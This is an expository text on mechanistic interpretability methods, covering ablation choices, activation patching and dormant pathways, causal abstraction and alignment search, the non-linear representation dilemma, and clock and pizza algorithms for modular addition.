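Removing the same components from a proposed circuit and from the full model can reveal that the circuit is incomplete. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. One alone recovers 100% of the behaviour, so a researcher who finds it might stop there. But if she removes its components from both her proposed circuit and the model, nothing remains of her circuit, while the model still performs the task using the other one.

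The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. When the researchers searched for the worst possible K, they found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's lead. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads failed even the easier tests. Yet its lead differed from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, so it would have ranked higher on the share of behaviour recovered despite being less complete.

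Whether an explanation needs the backup heads depends on its purpose. An explanation of how the model handles an ordinary sentence can treat them as minor, but they are needed to explain what happens after someone disables the name movers.

### What to put in place of an activation

Removing an activation by setting it to zero may push it far outside its normal range. Suppose a component outputs 9 or 11 depending on the order of the names in the prompt, and a later component subtracts 10, normally producing −1 or 1. If the first output is set to 0, the later component produces −10, which may disrupt the rest of the computation for reasons unrelated to the names. Replacing the first output with its average, 10, causes a smaller change, but the later component then produces 0, which doesn't normally occur either.

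Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they replaced activations with their average over sentences with three unrelated names. The original sentences always repeat one name, so an average over them would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which is part of what the circuit uses. Sheng and Fu point out that the choice of reference sentences can change which heads look necessary for this task. Swapping the two names leaves different information intact than changing the sentence's template does.

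An unnatural activation may also activate a hidden pathway, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines as a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects behaviour under an intervention. Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones may not reveal this problem. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the measure by planting hidden pathways in four language models, so that they knew which interventions relied on them. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", successful interventions that used a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than those that didn't.

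The apparent size of an effect also depends on how it is measured. If the right answer's lead over the wrong one falls from 3 to 1, it has shrunk by two thirds, but accuracy doesn't change because the model still gives the right answer. Wu and colleagues show how the lead can exaggerate an effect. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the other name taking the rest, the lead halves although the probabilities barely change. In one patching experiment on GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues reduced the lead by 46.7% but changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a large effect for one component, because three such components could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues regard it as a failure to find anything relevant.

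### How a patch can switch on a dormant pathway

The 46.7% patch copied only one direction of an activation and left the rest alone. For a direction v of length 1,

patched activation = target + (p_source − p_target) × v,

where p is how far each activation lies along v. If v carries a feature that the model uses, the patch overwrites that feature. But the patch can also change the output when v carries nothing of the kind.

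For example, suppose the tiny network gets input −1 in the target run and input 1 in the source run, so that units 1 and 2 hold (−1, 0) in the target and (1, 0) in the source. The experimenter patches along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers rise by the same amount. A point's position along the diagonal depends on the sum of its two numbers, and its distance to the side depends on their difference. The patch therefore takes the sum from the source, which is 1, and keeps the difference from the target, which is −1. The only point with that sum and difference is (0, 1), so the patch sets unit 2 to 1, even though unit 2 is 0 on every real input.

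In the table, unit 3 keeps its target value of −1 throughout.

| What the experimenter copies from the source | Units 1 and 2 afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Unit 1 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Unit 2 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both units | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The diagonal (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The other diagonal (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −3 |

Patching the first diagonal turns the output into 1, exactly as if the input had changed. The effect depends on both units in the diagonal. Unit 1 differs between the runs but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction disconnected. Unit 2 can affect the output but never differs between the runs, so they call its direction dormant. Patching along the sum of the two directions uses the variation in the disconnected one to activate the dormant one.

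They found the same pattern in the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired output. They looked for the order of the names in the layer 8 MLP block, which had seemed to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream just after that layer. The figures are the percentages by which each patch reduced the right name's lead. Above 100%, the wrong name is ahead on average.

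| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its activation space is disconnected, meaning that changes there don't affect the block's output. Removing the disconnected part of the patch eliminated most of its effect. Copying the whole activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. In the residual stream, the original patch, the patch without its disconnected part, and the whole-activation patch all had similar effects.

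The researchers then repeated the search using an MLP block with random weights. They patched the random block, added the resulting change in its output to the real block's output, and found a direction that worked even better than the original. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence of what the block has learned. They recommend patching the residual stream instead, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a given token passes through it.

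### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that the test for it can wrongly fail a good direction. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that unit 3, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the input to the output. But part of that direction is disconnected, because raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 does not change the output. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output only from −1 to −0.6, a fifth of the full effect.

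This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. If the remaining vector is rescaled to that length, it moves the output all the way to 1, so unit 3 passes. The misleading diagonal also passes, because its remainder points the same way. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the axes would give the diagonal the role of unit 3. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, which do different jobs.

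Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation will often have a disconnected part. They also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because each direction was trained and tested on its own pair of facts. Such a direction may only return a stored answer.

The two sides also differ over how to describe the same numbers. In the table for the tiny network, one diagonal raises the output by 2 and the other lowers it by 2. These could be described as two active pathways that always cancel, rather than as a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely because it would have to hold for practically every MLP block between two communicating components. They have the better case for the block in layer 8, since random weights work just as well there. But that evidence comes from the extra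 experiments, and the size of the disconnected part would not have settled the question.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. If an activation is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching all of it. In the tiny network the sum is exact, with effects of 2 for one diagonal, −2 for the other and 2 for unit 3 adding up to 2. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation has an effect in the opposite direction.

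On one published benchmark, patching trained directions scored a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, from rewarding ever larger effects to matching the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that it came largely from the training. But an excess doesn't prove a direction wrong, since even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept scored higher than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%).

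It is not yet known how often trained directions use hidden pathways in ordinary models. Liu and Chen looked for these pathways by forcing later neurons back into their range on natural inputs and checking whether the model still gave the patched answer. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on activity outside that range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task for directions that they had kept away from the model's main signal. These figures may be too low, because the check often misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unnatural. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a related problem in which the disconnected direction may encode a real feature that the model doesn't use for the task at hand.

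### Statistical tests and transfer to new prompts

A circuit's score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests for three common claims about circuits: that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is located in the circuit, and that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The hand-built circuits fitted this ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. Such tests make it harder to mistake a lucky score for evidence of a good circuit, but their results still depend on the choice of ablation and metric.

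Another kind of control is to test whether a component's activation does the same job elsewhere. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, did this for attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. For each kind of question, Quirke selected up to five heads whose removal did more damage to those answers than to answers of other kinds. Probes on these heads identified the kind of question with 76% to 93% accuracy.

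Quirke then ablated a head and restored its original activation at some positions in the same prompt, measuring

share repaired = (damage − remaining damage) / damage.

In Qwen, removing the five heads selected for time questions made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely on average. Restoring the most important head's activation over the question reversed 82% of the damage, compared with 6% over the answer. Many researchers would take this as good evidence that the head signals which operation the model should perform.

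If a head encodes which operation to perform, copying its activation from a question about adding time into one about subtracting time should make the model add. The patch raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209. But when Quirke patched between questions that required the same operation, as a control, the log-probability of the source question's answer rose more, by 1.338. The head was carrying over something general about the source question, which would have looked like a transfer of addition without the control.

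In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or groups of heads repaired damage when restored over the question, but none of them transferred an operation cleanly. Some had almost no effect, and others moved the scores the wrong way or no more than the controls did. Restoring one head that seemed to specialise in arithmetic repaired all the damage over the answer. But removing it caused about as many wrong answers on other tasks, mostly time questions, as on arithmetic, so it was no longer labelled an arithmetic head.

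A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one. Quirke showed that a known task direction raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unspecified. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, and the head experiments are closer to this second case. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a patch overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for a random patch of the same size. But only one of three training runs produced a network with a compact signal to patch.

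Quirke also tried adding a direction that separated plus from minus in questions such as (a + b) × c. Adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 32 failures would be (1 − p)³², which falls to 2.5% at p = 0.109. So the data rule out success rates much above 11% for that direction and that way of applying it, but they don't rule out a smaller effect.

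These results are evidence against the claim that the heads carry the requested operation in a form that works in other prompts. The heads could still be part of the mechanism, because a head may work only in combination with other activations from the same prompt. In that case, moving its activation alone into another prompt would fail even though the model relies on the head.

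## Matching an algorithm to a network

Most of the experiments described so far test one component or one direction at a time. To show that a network runs a particular algorithm, a researcher has to test the whole algorithm. She must state which activations correspond to which of its variables, then check that the network and the algorithm respond in the same way when she intervenes on both. Causal abstraction formalizes this check.

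It uses a map, τ, from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map, ω, from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the researcher allows,

τ(network run with i) = algorithm run with ω(i).

On the left, she intervenes on the network, lets it finish and translates the result. On the right, she translates the intervention first and carries it out on the algorithm. Both routes must give the same values. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose a version of this requirement in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* as an account of what it means for any system, including a brain, to implement a computation.

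One variable in the algorithm may correspond to several neurons. In one of their examples, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). One neuron alone is not always enough to tell whether x₁ and x₂ are equal, because each is also 0 when its difference is negative. The two activations match only when the inputs are equal, so a map can set the variable "same" to 1 whenever the activations match.

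### Scoring a match by hand

The usual interventions are interchange interventions, another name for activation patching from one input (the source) into another (the base). Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction.

Suppose a network runs XOR algorithm B, so one neuron holds r = a AND NOT b and another holds s = b AND NOT a. An investigator wrongly believes that it runs algorithm A, with q = a AND b in the first neuron. She takes (1,0) as the base and (0,0) as the source. In the network, r becomes 0 and s is already 0, so the output is 0. In algorithm A, p = a OR b stays at 1 and q is 0, so the prediction is 1, which doesn't match the network's output. The table shows all 16 pairs, with the network's output first and the prediction second.

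| Base | Source (0,0) | Source (0,1) | Source (1,0) | Source (1,1) | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 = 0 | 0 = 0 | 1 ≠ 0 | 0 = 0 | 3 |
| (0,1) | 1 = 1 | 1 = 1 | 1 = 1 | 1 ≠ 0 | 3 |
| (1,0) | 0 ≠ 1 | 0 ≠ 1 | 1 = 1 | 0 = 0 | 2 |
| (1,1) | 0 ≠ 1 | 0 ≠ 1 | 1 = 1 | 0 = 0 | 2 |

The score is 10/16 = 0.625. Matching the neuron to algorithm B's r would have given her 16/16. Even 0.625 overstates the match, because in four of the pairs the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and any correct algorithm passes. On the other 12 pairs she is right six times, which is what she could expect from tossing a coin.

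The choice of pairs also matters, because her wrong hypothesis would score 100% if she used only pairs in which both inputs have the same value of a. When a is 0, r and q are both 0 and the swap does nothing. When a is 1, r is 1 exactly when q is 0, so the neuron does carry q, but inverted.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a way to find such patterns. The researcher links two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then looks for tightly linked groups. Here she would find one group with a = 0 and another with a = 1, and see that her account fails for swaps between them. This helps repair a hypothesis, but if she reported only the scores within groups, the wrong algorithm would look perfect.

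According to Millière and Buckner, an algorithm that scores 100% exactly abstracts the network, and one that scores lower does so approximately. This holds only for the interventions tested, and several algorithms can score 100% on the same network, as Méloux and colleagues showed with their XOR networks. Agreement under matching interventions also does not establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this requires an explicit alignment, which assigns each of those variables its own block of the network's variables.

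### Learning the map

Variables in trained networks often share neurons. Suppose one neuron holds u + v and another holds u − v. The base input has u = 1 and v = 0, so the neurons hold (1, 1). The source input has u = 0 and v = 1, so they hold (1, −1). Copying the first neuron's source value into the base run changes nothing, and copying the second's changes both u and v. To change only u to its source value, the researcher has to intervene along the diagonal, which moves the neurons from (1, 1) to (0, 0).

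Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and a number of dimensions, k. The program starts with an arbitrary rotation R of the activations and computes

new activations = R⁻¹(rotated base, with k coordinates taken from the rotated source).

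The method runs the rest of the network after the swap and compares the output with the algorithm's prediction. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, then adjusts R to reduce the error while the network's weights stay fixed. After training R on many pairs, the researcher measures interchange accuracy on held-out pairs. A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap.

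A good score proves that someone can control the output through those k dimensions as the algorithm predicts, on inputs like those tested. Researchers sometimes conclude more. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, takes high interchange accuracy to mean that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis. But in the original experiments, researchers had already found perfect alignments for two variables, whether two items are equal and whether one word entails another, and on closer inspection the entailment alignment broke down into representations of the individual words. Swapping those words also swaps whether one entails the other, so the perfect score didn't show that the network had computed entailment at that point. The equality variable did not break down in this way.

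A low score is less conclusive. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the digit carried from one column to the next in four-digit arithmetic problems. In two versions of a model, the best alignment produced the predicted answer on 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. The scores were also very low on the problems used to select the alignment (3.1% and 9.4%), so overfitting isn't the main explanation. The models may not use a carry variable, or they may store it elsewhere or in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

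### Swaps that should make no difference

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test in which the researcher groups activations that should be interchangeable if her hypothesis is right. She replaces each activation with a random one from the same group and checks whether the network still does the task. Redwood's researchers applied the test to induction in a small language model and to a network that classifies sequences of parentheses.

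In the XOR example, the investigator who thinks the first neuron holds q has to treat its activations on (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) as interchangeable, because q is 0 on all three. But r is 1 on (1,0) and 0 on the other two. After random replacement, the network is right two times in three on (0,0), one time in three on (1,0), and always on the other two inputs. Average accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, so the hypothesis fails. If she groups the inputs by r instead, accuracy stays at 100%.

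A pass proves that the differences the hypothesis ignores don't affect the behaviour on the inputs tested, but not that the differences it keeps do. Someone who claims that the neuron's activation differs in some important way on all four inputs can only replace each activation with itself, so her claim passes automatically. Interchange accuracy is the better test of whether a difference matters, because the algorithm has to predict how the output changes.

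### A map that can match anything

Both rotations and neuron-by-neuron maps are choices that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

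- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in a suitable order and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
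- The network gets the task right on every input.

In a version of the proof for XOR, a researcher starts with a network that computes XOR with continuous activations. She numbers the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) from 1 to 4 and chooses a map that translates each input's activations into two coordinates, both equal to the input's number. If the base is (0,1) and the source is (1,1), their coordinates are (2,2) and (4,4), and replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (4,2). No real input has those coordinates, so the map may translate them back into any unused activations. If she wants the network to match algorithm A, with the first coordinate as q, the prediction is 0, so she picks activations that make the network output 0. For algorithm B, with the first coordinate as r, the prediction is 1, so she picks activations that make it output 1. Once she has done this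 for all 12 mixed pairs, the algorithm she chose has a perfect score.

The map is in effect a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. The general proof extends this to many layers and variables. There are always enough activations to assign, because uncountably many activations produce each output and there are only countably many swaps.

This only proves that a suitable map exists. To see whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the map. They began with small networks that take two pairs of items and answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. With rotations, the score for an algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, as if those variables were no longer accessible there. With non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in untrained networks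 with random weights.

The next experiment tested indirect object identification in Pythia models, using an algorithm that checks which of the two names is repeated first. Non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size tested. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model does the task, because untrained models don't.

The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. The formulas (x AND y) OR (y AND z) and y AND (x OR z) always give the same answer but have different intermediate values. The researchers trained one network to hold the first formula's intermediate values in particular neurons of its second layer, and another network to do the same with the second formula's. They then tested each network for both sets of values. The table gives approximate interchange accuracy in the second layer.

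| Formula the network was trained to use | Rotation, right formula | Rotation, wrong formula | Non-linear map, either formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x AND y) OR (y AND z) | 1 | 0.75 | Nearly 1 |
| y AND (x OR z) | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |

Rotations could distinguish the formula the network used from the one it didn't, but the non-linear map could not. Even with rotations, a wrong formula still scored well above chance.

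### Restricting the map to linear functions

Most researchers already allow only rotations or other linear maps. The proof doesn't apply to these maps, because they can't act as arbitrary lookup tables. In the Pythia experiments, the scores of rotations rose and fell roughly with the model's own ability at the task, but sometimes exceeded it. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests that even a rotation may itself learn part of the task. The experiment with the two formulas favoured rotations, because the researchers had trained the networks to keep each variable in separate neurons.

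Some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that repeat sequences and encode a symbol's position in the length of a vector, so no single direction isolates a position. As of 2025, they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find one.

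A more serious problem is that linear maps can also match algorithms that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features*, by several of the researchers behind the theorem, shows how this happens. Such a match requires one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that changes the output. A linear map can connect the two directions even if the network doesn't.

Suppose, for example, that a network does addition and contains a value, d, that is 1 when the ones digits carry and 0 when they don't, but the network never uses d. Raising another value, t, by 1 adds 10 to the answer, although t is 0 on all ordinary sums. The researcher's map uses the coordinates z = d + t and d. She swaps z while holding d fixed, so only t can change.

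| Base | Source | z before and after | t afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 (carries) | 18 + 11 (doesn't) | 1, then 0 | −1 | 81 instead of 91 |
| 18 + 11 (doesn't) | 27 + 64 (carries) | 0, then 1 | 1 | 39 instead of 29 |

An algorithm with a carry variable predicts exactly these answers, and it also correctly predicts that swaps between two sums of the same kind change nothing. Yet in this network d has no effect on t. If the map used z = d + t/2, the same swaps would change the answers by 20, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network has a carry worth 20.

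*Parasite Features* reports a similar result in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. The researchers could not find a carry variable with a rotation alone, but they could with a rotation followed by a linear adjustment to just two dimensions. Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. With the same kind of map, the researchers could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10. In Pythia-1B, they found a variable by which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural, although gender does not affect verb number in English.

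These cases resemble the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, but here the output direction may be one the model normally uses, so the altered activations need not look unusual. To recognise such cases, the researchers moved activations to many points in the two dimensions and recorded the outputs. For the false variables, the inputs differed along one diagonal and the outputs along the other. For subject-verb number agreement, a real variable, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

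Stricter limits on the map help somewhat. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, which should stop the map from stretching a small difference between inputs into a large change in output. But *Parasite Features* also proves that rotations, which never lengthen a vector, can produce false variables under stricter conditions. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids learning a map by keeping some of the network's activations, unchanged, as the variables of the simpler model. This removes the chance to fit a map to the desired answer, but the variables are only as easy to understand as the activations themselves.

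### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep a permissive definition of implementation. They compare the result to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition almost any physical object implements any computation. They argue that people can still use a strange map to control the network, so the network does implement the algorithm, but this need not explain much. In the XOR example, this view wrongly attributes the algorithm to the network, since the researcher put the answers into the map herself.

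They look for explanatory value in generalisation instead. If a child really judges whether two pairs of shapes are alike in the same way by comparing each pair first, she should be able to do the same with arrows once she can tell up from down. Similarly, a real alignment should help to predict what a network does with kinds of input that weren't used to find it. They cite work in which linear alignments predicted how models would handle variants of a task, such as a price given in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

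Geiger and colleagues also remark that the maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments were strikingly hard to learn. On the matching task, this was true for only one of the three algorithms tested, the one that stores the first item. Its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map, while the other two scored nearly perfectly with non-linear maps.

A test with new names supports the emphasis on generalisation. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment on indirect object identification, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training data. When they tested with names that were not in the training data, the non-linear map failed on an untrained 410-million-parameter Pythia model but still scored perfectly on the trained one. The map for the untrained model had apparently memorised facts about particular names.

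New inputs do not always expose a wrong algorithm, though. In the experiment with the two formulas, the non-linear map still matched both formulas on fresh random vectors. The false carry variable in Llama also worked on held-out sums. So this requirement catches maps that memorise, but not maps that exploit a regular property of the network. Catching those requires inputs on which the property does not match the proposed variable.

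### Penalising complexity and accounting for the rest

A penalty on complicated maps would rule out lookup tables, which grow quickly. With n inputs and one swapped coordinate, the table needs an entry for each of the n(n − 1) mixed pairs, or 999,000 entries for a thousand inputs. There is also some evidence that a map's complexity is informative. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, while one- and two-layer maps became perfect only as training went on. A simpler map was enough once the model had learned the task, perhaps because the model was by then doing more of the computation itself.

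Deciding how complex a map to allow is difficult. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which tries to explain networks through short descriptions of the parameters they use, acknowledges that no principled, general measure of computational simplicity exists yet. Even a perfect measure would probably not exclude the false carry variable, since z = d + t is about as simple as a map can be. Reporting the score for maps of increasing complexity may be more useful than picking one cut-off.

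The last reply is to require an explanation of the whole network. A map can match one variable while leaving most of the activations unexplained. The proof of the theorem depends on this, because spare neurons carry information about earlier variables forward. Forbidding any leftover information would be too strict, since a language model's activations at any point also serve other purposes. It is more reasonable to require that the proposed variables are needed for the task and that disturbing the leftover activations doesn't affect it. Tests of the rest of the network helped in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, although different sets of connections still scored equally well.

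An unrestricted map could satisfy even this demand. In the XOR example, the researcher could add a third coordinate for the leftover activations and arrange the lookup table so that swapping that coordinate never changes the answer. So the demand is useful only if she also restricts the map. With linear maps, the demand would have cast doubt on the carry variable in Llama, which the model could lose with almost no effect on its sums. The researchers are careful about this result, because later layers might have made up for the loss. To rule this out, someone would have to remove the two dimensions while holding the later components at their normal values, as Wang and colleagues did when measuring the direct effect of the name movers.

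## Cases where rival algorithms were told apart

Researchers have been most successful at telling rival algorithms apart in small networks trained on arithmetic, where they can test every possible input and write each candidate algorithm as a formula. Two disputes, one about addition and one about rearranging objects, are documented well enough to follow from the first explanation to the latest.

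### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo n keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by n. A clock adds modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but only much later learned to add the rest, a delayed jump in accuracy that researchers call grokking.

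They found that the trained network treats each number as a point on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency. Two trigonometric identities then give the point for a + b:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

To score a possible answer c, the network combines these with the cosine and sine of wc:

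score of c = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

This is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

For example, take 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, so that neighbouring numbers are 72° apart. The number 3 sits at 216°, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 sits at 288°, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The identities give (−0.81, 0.59), which is the position of 2, at 144°. The scores for 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network outputs 2.

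One circle isn't enough modulo 113, because at frequency k = 1 an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, which scores 1. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues read much of this directly from the weights. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The functions cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93–98% of the variation in the matching combinations of neuron activations. The researchers also removed frequencies from the scores and measured the loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the right answers. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss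 a great deal, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. If the explanation had left out an important part of the mechanism, removing everything else should have raised the loss.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this algorithm the clock and found that similar networks can use a different one. The paper compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give every token the same weight. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, so someone who examined only the circles would probably conclude that both used the clock.

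The clock has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, which ordinary attention makes possible. With fixed attention, it is easier to add the two points, and the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the pizza starts by finding their midpoint. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the midpoint's direction identifies the sum. But the midpoint's angle is half the one needed, and the midpoint may lie on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the angle solves both problems. The network's neurons use ReLU, which outputs 0 for any negative total, so a pair of them can compute an absolute value, and |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t.

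The two algorithms give different scores:

clock: score of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On an ordinary clock face, with one circle, the right answer for four pairs that add up to 8 would score as follows.

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
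| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish the two pairs, even though their sums are different.

The right answer's score depended strongly on a − b in the network with fixed attention, as the pizza formula requires, but only weakly in the network with ordinary attention. To measure this, Zhong and colleagues divided the spread of scores among pairs with the same a − b by the spread among all pairs. The ratio is 0 if the score depends only on a − b. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

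They also compared gradients, which measure how much a score changes with a small change in one input. Since the pizza uses only the midpoint of a and b, changing a has the same effect as changing b. In the clock, the effect of changing a depends on b, and vice versa, so the two gradients usually differ. The average similarity between the gradients was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

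These patterns were good evidence against the clock in the network with fixed attention. They were weaker evidence for the pizza, because Zhong and colleagues had proposed it to explain them. A further test kept one circle at a time and deleted the others. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Researchers who tested only the clock formula might have taken 75% as support for it.

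The network also contained by-products in Craver's sense. Next to each of its three main circles was another with half the spacing, on which pairs that had been nearly opposite were close together. When the researchers kept only one of these extra circles, a formula for them explained about 97% of the variation in scores. Yet they contributed little to the final answers. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra circles formed early in training to cover the pizza's blind spot and later became almost redundant. The clock has no such blind spot, so there is no reason to expect extra circles in a network that uses it.

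In the clock network, the right answer's score on a single circle varied with a + b, which the formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the last step is imprecise when only one circle remains.

"The Clock and the Pizza" reports which algorithm appeared in many networks trained with attention set at different points between fixed and ordinary. Networks closer to fixed attention mostly used the pizza and those closer to ordinary attention used the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary was closer to ordinary attention. Some intermediate networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

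This comparison covered only networks whose numbers formed circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work. So the choice between clock and pizza is settled for the two networks they studied closely, but many networks that add perfectly may use neither.

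### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a sum into smaller sums. For example, one can add 50 and 51 modulo 91 by adding them modulo 7, which gives 3, and modulo 13, which gives 10. The answer is 10, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves both remainders.

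A prime such as 59 can't be split this way, but a network can do something similar. A neuron with a given frequency is active for answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, though they may be far apart as ordinary numbers. Each neuron narrows down the possible answers, and neurons with different frequencies together leave only one. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

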